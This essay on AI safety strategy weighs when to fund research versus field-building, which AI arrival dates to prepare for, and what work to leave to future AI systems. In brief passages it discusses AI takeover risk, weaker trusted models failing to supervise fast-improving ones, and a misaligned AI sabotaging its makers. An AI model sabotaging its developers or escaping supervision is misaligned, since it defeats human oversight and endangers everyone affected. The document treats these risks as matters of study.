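Adding teams can help even when none of them can work faster. The memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) calls for more parallel work. It argues that the existing teams may not have enough time for a long sequence of steps, and that the field should pursue approaches likely to fail for different reasons. If each team has a 10% chance of solving a problem within ten years, the chance that at least one of ten fully independent teams succeeds is about 65%, but ten teams that share a mistaken assumption may do no better than one.

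Having to do the steps in sequence stops being a reason to start early when the whole sequence would take longer than the time remaining. If the funder's theory needs eighteen years of work and she expects AI within ten, starting today won't complete it before then. She would need another reason to begin, such as that later AI systems could use an unfinished theory.

### Two early research programmes

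In 2014, Ord expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most specific research for later decades. Some researchers did specific work anyway, and two of their programmes had very different results.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour, a second system learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the first system trained on those predictions. The researchers first tested the method on video games and simulated robots. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

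This work came more than twenty years early by the forecasts Ord cited, yet companies were using it within five years. The method worked on the AI systems of 2017 and gave its inventors quick results, so they didn't have to guess what AI would look like in 2040. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots might have invented something similar by 2022 without the earlier paper, so this success is weaker evidence against Ord than it seems. The method also helped make chatbots commercially attractive, which may have brought advanced AI closer.

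MIRI's 2014 agenda was much longer-term. It concerned "agent foundations", the basic theory of how a highly capable reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. In 2015 and 2016, MIRI gave itself the top grade for work that included reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, but grades of 1 and 2 for work on specifying what an AI system should value. The programme was therefore producing results, but more slowly on some of the problems closest to practical safety.

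MIRI changed its priorities in 2017, partly because its staff had come to think AGI might arrive sooner and might resemble existing machine learning. Their forecast had changed only modestly, and they still saw a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, but the change was enough to make other research look better. MIRI began new projects, most of which it kept private, and its yearly spending rose from about $1.75 million in 2016 to more than $7.4 million in 2020.

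The people running the new projects judged them less successful than the old ones. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then its executive director, who said the main project had "largely failed". He said this was partly because progress was slow relative to the arrival of AGI, and he didn't know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's execution. Waiting had not protected MIRI from choosing badly, even though it started these projects three years after the 2014 agenda and with more information.

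MIRI made policy and communications its main priorities in 2023, and in June 2024 it announced that its agent foundations team would leave to continue as independent researchers. The team evidently still thought the subject worth studying. Its theory might prove useful later, but so far the preference-learning work has influenced real AI systems far more. Both programmes, like Giving What We Can, were chosen as examples in hindsight.

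### How the AI safety field grew

Capacity-building after 2014 is easier to measure. In 2022, about 400 people worked full-time at organisations devoted to AI safety. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, including roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The number in technical research grew by an average of 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. The totals are rough because they omit many academics and Chinese research groups but include some people who spend only part of their time on AI safety.

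The number of AI safety papers grew much faster. An AI model classified the titles and abstracts of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. It identified 9 safety papers in 2019, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The boundary between safety and other research is blurred, but classification errors are unlikely to explain most of such a large increase.

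Most of these papers now come from outside the field's own institutions. In 2019, five of the nine had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. This fits both Ord's warning that mainstream researchers might eventually do the work anyway and his hope that early research would make the subject respectable enough to attract them. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what mainstream researchers would have done without the early field.

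The growth rate offers a rough test of Ord's claim that early capacity-building could be worth ten times as much. Suppose ten extra people joined the technical field in 2014 and their number then grew by 21% a year. By 2025, they and their recruits would have done about 375 person-years of work, 3.4 times the 110 that the original ten would have done if they had recruited nobody. If growth continued at the same rate, the ratio would reach ten in about 2033 and 21 by 2038.

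These figures favor capacity-building because they attribute all the later growth to the first members. ChatGPT and the money flowing into AI probably attracted many people who had never met anyone from the early field. In January 2026, a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the community should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. One commenter said yes, because the community still had too little talent and power for the problems it faced. Comments from a few volunteers can't settle the question, but they suggest that some people in the movement think it followed Ord's advice too little.

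The same advice has different consequences now. If the technical field keeps growing at 21% a year, adding one person in 2026 will mean about ten more people in the field by 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it will mean only about one and a half more, and the new recruits will have barely finished their training.

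## Which arrival dates to prepare for

The funder's new field and her policy paper suit different arrival dates, so she has to decide which dates to prepare for. The most likely date isn't always the best choice. Suppose AI is four times as likely to arrive late as early, but a grant aimed at early arrival would do ten times as much good if AI arrives early as a grant aimed at late arrival would do if AI arrives late. If neither grant does any good otherwise, the early one is worth two and a half times as much in expectation.

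Leverage is the good that a unit of work does if advanced AI arrives on a particular date. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have given far more attention to the probability of each date than to leverage, although the choice of which dates to prepare for depends on both.

### Why work is worth more when there is less of it

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report on early and late AI concerns problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows even roughly how hard they are. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains how to estimate the value of working on them. It assumes that a problem has a threshold: people solve it once they have done enough work, and everything before that point achieves nothing. Someone who can't place the threshold within a factor of ten might think it as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 person-years as between 1,000 and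 10,000. If x is the smallest amount of work that could plausibly be enough and y is the largest, the chance that z person-years will solve the problem is:

Chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

With x at 100 and y at 10,000, every doubling of the total adds 15 percentage points, whether the field goes from 200 person-years to 400 or from 4,000 to 8,000. One more person-year adds:

Extra chance of success = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

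The value of an extra person-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total. One more person-year adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success if researchers complete only 200 before AI arrives, but about 0.011 if they complete 2,000. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt moves from single problems to whole areas of work, such as a research field or a campaign for several related laws.

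The formula fails when part of the work has a known minimum size. Suppose an inspection agreement needs 1,000 person-years of routine negotiation as well as an unknown amount of research. If AI arrives after only 200 person-years of work, one more would have achieved nothing. The formula also assumes that the problem is solvable. A funder who sees a 50% chance that nobody could solve it should halve the value of working on it, and the chance that it is unsolvable may be higher for an early deadline than for a late one.

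### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt compared a little extra work on AI that arrives soon, within 20 years of 2015, with the same amount of work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. His first model multiplies three ratios:

Value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability that AI arrives in each period. The relevance, n, is how useful today's work will be compared with work done just before AI arrives, which accounts for nearsightedness. The last ratio compares r, the total work that people will have done on each problem by the time they need the answer. This ratio is inverted because an extra person-year is worth less when more work has been done.

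Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the numbers. They discussed the probabilities before estimating them, but estimated the other ratios without discussing them first. The last row is for a second model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
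| Total work by arrival, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done by 2015, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though the typical respondent thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

This model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. The second model assumes the opposite, that work attracts more work in proportion. If a grant adds 1% to all the work people have ever done on a problem, the total stays 1% higher from then on. Under the logarithmic formula, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the future total no longer matters. The funder only needs to know how large a percentage her grant adds now, and it adds more where people have done less:

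Value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (h_later / h_soon)

Here h is the work already done. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on later arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier arrival.

Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The second favours later arrival partly because it assumes both fields grow exponentially until AI arrives. The geometric mean of the two results makes early work about 1.5 times as valuable, which he took as weak support for doing more of it. He was more confident that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good project of one kind will often beat a typical project of the other.

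One respondent's estimate can reverse either result. If the other medians stayed the same, using the estimate of the person who expected only 1.4 times as much total work on the later problem would lower the first model's result from 3.3 to 0.46. Two of the five estimates of past work, 6.5 and 10, would raise the second model's result from 0.66 to 1.4 and 2.2, respectively. The highest probability ratio, 1.7, would raise it to 5.1.

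The first result also depends on assuming that returns diminish as fast as the logarithmic formula implies. If the chance of success grew with the square root of total work, a tenfold difference in effort would change the value of an extra person-year by a factor of only 3.2. The advantage of early work would then fall from a factor of 3.3 to about 1.04. Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions.

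He also suspected that fear of embarrassment kept people away from early scenarios. Someone who gives early arrival a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted those years. Ord believes that people who work on AI risk have since overcome this reluctance and may even be betting on early arrival. Another reader of Ord's essay disagrees, because much research on problems other than alignment doesn't address how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

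### The same models with numbers for 2026

If Cotton-Barratt's periods of 20 and 50 years began in 2026, Ord's distribution would make early arrival about 2.2 times as likely as later arrival, which is ten times the median ratio of 2015. But a 20-year period no longer separates the funder's options, since both her policy paper and her ten-year field would fit within it. Cotton-Barratt set the boundary where he thought strategies would diverge, and he invited readers to move it. The funder might now define "early" as within five years and "late" as the fifteen years after that.

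The table reruns the first model with these periods. It is an illustration, since nobody has surveyed researchers on the new ratios. It keeps the old median for relevance and compares the total work done by 2029 with the total done by 2038. If a field grows at a steady rate, its total work to date grows at the same rate. Technical AI safety has been growing by about 21% a year, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) reports about 30% for policy, governance and advocacy.

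| Assumptions | Probability ratio | Relevance ratio | Total-work ratio | Value of early work relative to late work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's probabilities, 21% growth | 0.54 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Ord's probabilities, 30% growth | 0.54 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Ord's probabilities, 10% growth | 0.54 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Kokotajlo's older probabilities, 21% growth | About 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.6 | About 10 |

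The 8.6 figure is probably too high. The 30% rate comes from fitting a straight line to the number of people, and a field that adds the same number of people annually grows by a smaller percentage each year.

Now that the field is larger, one more person adds less value whichever arrival date turns out to be right, but the ratio between the dates stays the same unless the extra people favour one date. If funders responded to the first row by doubling the work relevant to early arrival, without changing the total for late arrival, that row's ratio would fall from 4.5 to about 2.3.

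The growth model now favours work on late arrival more strongly. In 2015 the median respondent thought people had done three times as much work on later AI, but today much safety research concerns language models that already exist. If people have now done twice as much work on early arrival as on late arrival, Ord's probabilities give an early-to-late value ratio of 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27, which makes late work 3.7 times as valuable. Kokotajlo's older probabilities give a ratio of 0.6. The factor of two is a guess, but Ord's probabilities would favour late work even if past work were evenly split.

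The two models' results differed by a factor of five in 2015, and under Ord's probabilities they now differ by a factor of about 17, so the answer depends more than it did on what a grant does. If the policy paper helps officials directly and inspires little other work, the first model fits it better, and she should write it for early arrival. The second model fits her new field better, because the field exists mainly to attract and train people. But even that model overstates the field's value in early scenarios, because it counts recruits before they have finished their training.

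### What avoiding a takeover is worth at different dates

Cotton-Barratt's models compare only the chances of preventing a catastrophe. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, also covers how good the future would be afterwards. Taylor and MacAskill consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each date is.

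In the 2027 scenario, a leading US company automates its research before governments or most industries have adopted much AI, and better software then rapidly speeds up progress. In the 2035 scenario, society has had almost a decade to get used to AI, but China may be ahead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower, which gives institutions more warning.

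They separate work that makes an AI takeover less likely from work that improves the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup:

Value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

Value of improving the future = improvement × chance of avoiding a takeover

For the first formula, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover. They assumed that almost all the value lies in reaching a nearly ideal future, and that this requires four things to go well. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell, then MacAskill's.

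| Condition over the next century | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling almost all resources does not happen | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and reach workable compromises | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
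| Published result | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |
| Result of multiplying the rows | 0.210, 0.0436 | 0.275, 0.0681 | 0.157, 0.0420 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14. MacAskill's multiply to 0.042 instead of 0.043, a negligible difference. On the published figures, Taylor would need to reduce takeover risk by 93% more in 2045 than in 2035 to do as much good, but the correction lowers this to 75%. It also lowers the advantage of 2027 over 2045 from 1.5 times to about 1.3. Both still rank 2035 as the most valuable date, and Taylor still ranks 2027 second.

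Taylor's and MacAskill's absolute results for 2027 differ by a factor of almost five, mainly because MacAskill is much less confident that people with good enough values will have power. This disagreement cancels out when either of them compares dates. By Taylor's estimates, a reduction in takeover risk in 2035 is worth 1.29 times as much as an equal reduction in 2027. By MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much.

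Taylor's reasoning about concentrated power explains part of the advantage of the middle date. She thinks the chance that the United States gains a decisive lead over the rest of the world falls from 85% if advanced AI arrives in 2027 to 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045, and that the chance of a coup following such a lead falls from 22% to 10% to 7%. For China, she thinks the chance of a decisive lead rises from 10% to 30% to 50%, with a roughly 50% chance of extreme concentration of power after it. Combining these figures gives a total risk of about 24% in 2027, 21% in 2035 and 27% in 2045, close to the figures in the table. The total is lowest in 2035 because the risk from a US coup falls quickly at first, while the risk from a Chinese lead keeps rising.

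In the table, the two rows on values and reflection contribute more to 2035's advantage over 2027 than the row on extreme concentration of power, although Forethought identifies that concentration as the main reason the future is worth less if AI arrives in 2027. The concentration row alone makes 2035 only 5% better by Taylor's estimates and 8% better by MacAskill's. If the values and reflection rows were the same for both dates, the total advantage of 2035 would shrink to 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. The categories overlap, since rule by 100 people also counts under values, but most of the advantage depends on probabilities that Taylor calls "illegible guesses".

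Taylor and MacAskill don't put much weight on the ranking. They first expected later arrival to be better, but changed their minds partly because of China's growing chance of leading. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Their arithmetic shows how to include the value of the future, but it is little evidence of which date is best.

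The advice differs by occupation. Experienced researchers and policymakers who work on takeover risk and can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival, because it would leave too little time to train others. They need to reduce the risk only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2027 as in 2035 for early work to have more leverage.

Forethought recommends that funders aim closer to 2035. If AI arrives in 2027, funders may have tens of billions of dollars but too few projects that can use the money well. A later arrival gives organisations time to grow, and slower progress after automation might give funders a long period in which to hire AI researchers. The funder's ten-year field would mature in 2036, a year after the recommended date, so she would need useful results from it before then.

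People trying to improve how the future goes if a takeover is avoided should tentatively prepare for advanced AI to arrive in 2045. Taylor and MacAskill think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late, so these improvements would have a better chance of mattering. They aren't sure that larger improvements will be possible by then than if AI arrives sooner. Researchers will understand the problems better, but they may have lost their current close ties to leading AI companies, especially if governments take over development or China moves ahead.

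### The case for concentrating on early arrival

The reader of Ord's essay who expects a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years thinks most people should prepare for early arrival, mainly because their work would have more leverage if AI arrives early. He argues that early scenarios are more neglected and easier to plan for, since less will have changed and people reason better about concrete, nearby events than about distant ones. He also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, and thinks most kinds of work do more good when the danger is greater.

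Forethought largely agrees about the danger. Many proposals for preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. This works less well if the stronger systems improve too quickly for the weaker ones to keep up, which is more likely if AI arrives early. But today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than later systems trained in some other way, for example by winning strategy games.

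Delaney similarly argues that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, most of it may come from unusually early arrival. Half of it might fall in the earliest fifth of possible arrival dates, which would require the average risk in that fifth to be four times the average in the rest. But preparation does the most good for arrival dates where the risk is high and people have time to reduce it.

Preparing for early arrival first may also keep more options open. If advanced AI turns out to be further off, people can switch to longer projects, but someone who starts a twenty-year plan can't finish it if AI arrives in two. One commenter on Delaney's essay concludes that people should do early-arrival work now and late-arrival work later. That is reasonable for work that takes a year whenever it starts, but Delaney and Forethought both recognise that it fails for research whose steps must be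 done in sequence and for movements that need decades to grow.

Delaney finds the reasons to prepare for early arrival slightly stronger and suggests acting as if AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of one's forecast. In Ord's distribution, that is about 2033, whereas the median is 2038. Delaney acknowledges that people should ideally weigh every date, and that even those who share a forecast should specialise in different dates. Employees of leading AI companies can act on very early dates, while secondary-school students will have more influence if AI arrives late. Someone who thinks the current US government is unlikely to regulate AI also has a reason to prepare for later dates.

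### Which estimates decide the choice

The two sides mostly agree that scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early are more dangerous and more neglected. They reach different conclusions because a few other estimates can outweigh the danger and neglect.

**How close the world is to disaster.** A small amount of work may matter most when success and failure are about equally likely. The logistic success curve, which Delaney mentions, assumes that a unit of work multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. If P is the chance of success and s is a small constant, then:

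Increase in the chance of success ≈ s × P × (1 − P)

If the takeover risk is 30% when AI arrives early and 5% when it arrives late, the same work does 4.4 times as much good in the early case. If the risks are 95% and 60%, the work does five times as much good in the late case, because avoiding takeover is so unlikely in the early one. An optimist and a severe pessimist can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous and still prepare for different dates.

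**How well work transfers between dates.** The reader who favours early arrival expects work aimed at it to stay fairly useful if AI arrives late, and thinks the reverse is less true. Let a be the share of late work's value that early-focused work would provide if AI arrived late, and b the share of early work's value that late-focused work would provide if AI arrived early. Early-focused work is better when:

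Value of early work / value of late work > (1 − a) / (1 − b)

If a is 60% and b is 20%, early-focused work is the better choice whenever the ratio exceeds 0.5. Cotton-Barratt's growth model gave 0.66 in 2015, so with these values early-focused work would have been better even under the model that had favoured preparing for later arrival. With the illustrative 2026 figure of 0.27, preparing for late arrival would still be better.

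Early-focused work can also do harm if AI arrives late. One person who replied to this reader worried that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify building more powerful systems themselves. A commenter in a separate discussion warned against gambles that make sense only to someone overconfident that AI will come soon. If a project's harm in the late case equals half the good that late-focused work would have done, a is −50%. With b still at 20%, the ratio then has to exceed about 1.9. This risk is probably small for publishing a safety technique but could be large for staking a movement's reputation on a prediction for 2028.

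**Whether preventing a takeover is the main task.** The same reader is most persuaded by the objection that perhaps much of the work should go towards improving a future without a takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He doubts both parts but is very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively accept the second. Whether preventing a takeover is the main task may matter more to the funder than the difference between 0.21 and 0.27, since a field of AI inspection could prevent a takeover, limit a government's ability to seize power with AI, or both.

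Which date to prepare for depends partly on how likely each one is. Suppose an experienced researcher could reduce takeover risk by three units if AI arrives by the end of 2027 and by one unit if it arrives around 2035. Multiplying these reductions by Taylor's values gives 0.63 and 0.27, so preparing for the earlier date has 2.3 times the leverage of preparing for the later one. With MacAskill's values, it has 1.9 times the leverage. The researcher should still prepare for 2035 if AI is more than about twice as likely to arrive then.

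Under Ord's distribution, advanced AI is more than twice as likely to arrive around 2035 as by the end of 2027, with about a 20% chance between 2033 and 2037 and roughly 6% by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% or more, which leaves at most 65% for all later dates combined. Even if that entire 65% fell around 2035, arrival then would be less than twice as likely as arrival before 2028. The two sources forecast somewhat different milestones, but two people who agree completely about leverage could still give the same researcher opposite advice if they rely on different forecasts.

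## Leaving work for later AI systems

Once the funder has chosen an arrival date to prepare for, she still has to decide who should do the work. AI systems may soon do part of the inspection field's research faster and more cheaply than the people she would hire this year, so she could pay for some of it now and leave the rest until the tools are better. How long she should wait depends on how fast the tools improve at the kind of research she needs.

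### When waiting finishes a job sooner

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out the simplest version of this problem in a 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. An astronomer with a very long calculation might then finish earlier by waiting to buy a better computer than by starting immediately.

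Suppose the job would take T months on today's computer, speed doubles every D months, and the astronomer waits s months before buying:

Time until the job is done = s + T × 2^(−s/D)

Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term. If D is 18, it also cuts the running time by about 4%, so the wait pays for itself only when 4% of the running time is more than a month. The exact condition for waiting at all, which comes from setting the derivative of the formula to zero at s = 0, is:

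T > D / ln 2

With D at 18 months, the threshold is about 26 months. The astronomer should start a shorter job immediately. She should put off a longer one until it would take exactly 26 months on the newest machine, because waiting beyond that point costs more time than it saves:

Best wait = (D / ln 2) × ln(T × ln 2 / D)

A job that would take 41.2 months if started today is worth delaying for a year, because it then finishes in month 38, about three months earlier.

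The gain from waiting can nearly disappear if the tools stop improving. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation for physicists and warns that Moore's law, the trend behind the doubling, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. For a 60-month job, the best wait is 22 months, and the work is then finished at month 48. But if progress stopped after the first year and the astronomer still waited 22 months, she would finish only about two weeks earlier than if she had started immediately.

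She also has to buy one computer and keep it. Someone who rents AI systems can start today and move to a better one when it appears. If she always uses the latest system and loses nothing by switching, her finishing time is:

Time until the job is done = (D / ln 2) × ln(1 + T × ln 2 / D)

The table compares the options for tools that double in speed every 18 months. Each figure is the month in which the job finishes.

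| Length of job with today's tools | Wait, then use one tool | Start now, switch once at the best time | Start now, always use the latest tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 (no wait) | 20 | 17 |
| 60 months | 48 | 38 | 31 |
| 120 months | 66 | 57 | 45 |

When switching is possible, a researcher who starts now always finishes first, but her early months of work contribute little. If the researcher with the 120-month job did nothing for the first year, she would finish less than three months later than if she had started immediately, and her funder would save a year's salaries. Whether finishing earlier is worth the money depends on what else the money could be used for and how likely AI is to arrive between the two finish dates.

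A deadline changes the question from how soon the job finishes to how much work gets done in time. If the deadline is L months away and the researcher can't switch tools, the work she completes, measured in months of work at today's speed, is:

Work done = (L − s) × 2^(s/D)

She completes the most work by starting D/ln 2 months before the deadline, where D is the doubling time in months, or immediately if the deadline is closer than that. With five years to go and an 18-month doubling time, she should wait 34 months. She would then complete 96 months' worth of work, compared with 60 if she started now.

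Waiting for later AI systems is dangerous when nobody knows the deadline. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive after two years or five. Waiting produces an average of 48 months' worth of work, compared with 42 from starting now, but it has a 50% chance of producing none. If the funder needs only 20 months' worth of work to have a usable inspection method, starting now is certain to provide it, while waiting provides it only half the time.

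AI may improve much faster than computers did in 1999. If it doubled the speed of some kind of research every five months, the job length above which waiting helps would fall to about seven months. Delaying a year-long job by almost four months would then make sense, but the job would finish only one month sooner, and only if AI sped up all of it.

Waiting for later AI systems wouldn't speed up the negotiations between governments, which might take six of the funder's ten years. With an 18-month doubling time, waiting for the optimal period would shorten the four years of research by six months, including the wait. If the talks can't begin until the research is done, the field would take nine and a half years instead of ten. If the talks can run alongside the research, every month she put them off would delay the field by a month.

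### The case for postponing questions about advanced AI

The Effective Altruism Forum post that recommends postponing the design of a legal system for humans and superhuman AI agents extends the argument to all of AI strategy, meaning research on how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI. It argues that the subject has more open questions than its few researchers can answer, and that AI systems, along with growing human interest, will eventually provide far more research capacity.

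Suppose research capacity grows a hundredfold and the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total work done, as in the logarithmic formula for problems of unknown difficulty. A month spent today on a question that nobody needs answered until after the increase is then worth about 1% of what it would be without the increase. The paper therefore recommends that today's researchers concentrate on decisions people must make before the increase, and on making AI-assisted research arrive sooner or work better.

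They guess that the hundredfold increase is about five years away, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15 years, and add a month or two for the new capacity to produce something. By the central guess, the increase would come halfway through the funder's ten-year project. If it took 15 years, it would come five years after the field had matured.

For questions about the later stages of AI development, the authors start by assuming that researchers should wait, and then look for reasons to make an exception. They would postpone:

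- how to divide distant galaxies and enforce the division
- how to prevent coups that only very powerful AI would make possible
- exactly what goals a misaligned AI system would need to have to accept a deal instead of sabotaging its makers
- how companies should respond, in detail, when AI systems report on their own welfare
- much of the work on aligning superintelligence that assumes it will arrive in a world like today's

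They would keep working on nearer dangers, such as a coup using AI only slightly better than today's. They also want to know which of a government's checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the government's work, because people have to repair those in advance. Even for questions they would postpone, they recommend a low-effort first attempt in case they have misjudged the timing.

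Work on basic concepts is another exception. AI systems may learn to do research using existing concepts before they can come up with better ones. If so, a person who clarifies a concept now could improve a great deal of later AI research. One commenter doubted that such work was worth it, since it is slow and hard to evaluate, but gave a different reason to do some research early. Researchers who have worked on a question may be better at automating it, just as people find it easier to hire for a job they know how to do themselves.

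Whether work on AI welfare can wait depends on how broadly one defines the question. The commenter agreed that researchers could put off the detailed questions, but thought that people should work now to keep bad norms from becoming permanent. A philosopher in 2035 may understand AI welfare much better than one in 2026 and still be unable to undo a habit that companies adopted in 2027.

### How much a chance of later AI help should count

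Ord replied that the argument works if researchers can tell which questions will later receive a hundred times as much work. Usually they can't be sure. Let p be the chance that this happens, and suppose that otherwise nobody does any appreciable extra work. Then the value of working on the question now, as a share of its value if no AI help were coming, is:

Share of value kept = (1 − p) + p/100

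| Chance that AI later does 100 times as much work | Share of value kept | How much better than an unaffected question it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2 times |
| 75% | 26% | 4 times |
| 90% | 11% | 9 times |
| 95% | 6% | 17 times |
| 99% | 2% | 50 times |

Ord rounds the 50% case to halving and the 90% case to dividing by ten. Halving often won't change a person's plans, because their best project is fairly often more than twice as good as the best one in another category. He concludes that later AI help should count as one factor in choosing a question but shouldn't rule questions out.

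The same arithmetic applies to how a community divides its effort. With logarithmic returns, a question with a 50% chance of being overtaken should receive half as much work as an equally important question with no such chance, and one with a 90% chance should receive a tenth as much. Ord points out that this is considerably more work than the post's low-effort first attempt.

He also suspected that using only two extreme cases, a hundred times as much work or none, might affect the result. Adding a middle case suggests that the effect is small. With a 10% chance of no extra work, a 40% chance that the total becomes ten times as large and a 50% chance that it becomes a hundred times as large, the question keeps 14.5% of its value. It keeps 11% if the full 90% goes to the hundredfold case. In both versions, most of the remaining value comes from the chance that there is no extra work.

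A co-author of the post accepted the mathematics but doubted that a percentage reduction was the right way to think about the problem. If work done today matters mainly when AI help doesn't arrive in time, the co-author argued, researchers should picture that situation and ask how much good they could do in it. Such a future would probably be much worse than one with timely help, but work might do either more or less good there. If work did three times as much good there, work on a question with a 90% chance of later AI help would keep about 30% of its value instead of about 10%. Researchers might also do more good by making timely help more likely than by preparing for its absence. Ord agreed with both points and added that someone working on a late-stage question can do the project as if no AI advice were coming.

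They still disagreed about whether anyone can be more than 90% confident that the help will come. The author thought that such confidence was often reasonable. People in charge won't always use AI as early as they could, but once a task becomes very easy, someone will probably do it. Before the industrial revolution, a person could have predicted with some confidence that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. Tools for strategic research also seem an obvious thing to build, and plenty of people would want them.

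Ord could see reaching 90% for some questions but not for many. Independent researchers might not have access to the best AI systems. The answer might have to exist well before the decision, so that people have time to get used to it. AI might also become excellent at engineering long before it is competent at conceptual or philosophical work. If these three obstacles were independent, each would need a probability below about 3.5% for the chance of avoiding all three to exceed 90%.

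The difference between 90% and 99% matters because a question worth a ninth of its full value at 90% is worth a fiftieth at 99%. The Moon example doesn't settle the matter, since engineers had more than a century of industrial growth before the first landing, whereas the final decisions about advanced AI could come within months of the tools that would help people make them.

### Work that people can't leave until later

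In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the view that people need to solve only the alignment problem, because an aligned superintelligence could then solve everything else. They partly agree. For example, they see little point in starting a large effort to search for drugs by hand if AI is about to transform drug discovery. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to become experts in case it affects other problems.

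Deferral fails if the problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. AI could damage public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage. A small group could also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. More powerful systems might later be capable of restoring the balance of power, but the people who had seized control would be the ones instructing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI systems to help willing and already powerful humans than to take over by themselves.

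Sometimes people can delay the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, at least for a time. Someone would have to negotiate the agreement, but governments could then use superintelligent advice to decide how to govern settlement, including how to divide galaxies, before it began.

The chance to influence a problem may also come before the problem does. Countries are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones they build later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicted that governments would probably make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had lasted almost 60 years with little change, so if AI produced a better proposal in 2032, it might have to wait for the next round of agreements.

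Other work takes years however good the advice is. Governments need time to negotiate treaties, and officials need time to learn enough to judge what an AI system tells them. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, and those in charge when superintelligence arrives will decide what to ask it. Voters and company boards may therefore have to choose these leaders before its advice is available.

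Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to share the gains if it builds superintelligence first. Suppose the winner would keep 80% of the world's resources and give the loser 20%, and both countries value resources by their square root, so that a fifth of everything is worth 45% as much as the whole. Each would then prefer the agreement if it thought its own chance of winning was below about 81%. A country far enough ahead would refuse, and advice from a superintelligence would not change its interests. The deal also needs a way to enforce the winner's promise, which may be the harder part.

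People can change how soon AI help arrives and who gets it. Researchers could collect data and define questions precisely in advance, so that AI systems can start work on those questions as soon as they are able. Governments could change procurement rules that would keep officials from using advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting this help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful when technology is changing very fast.

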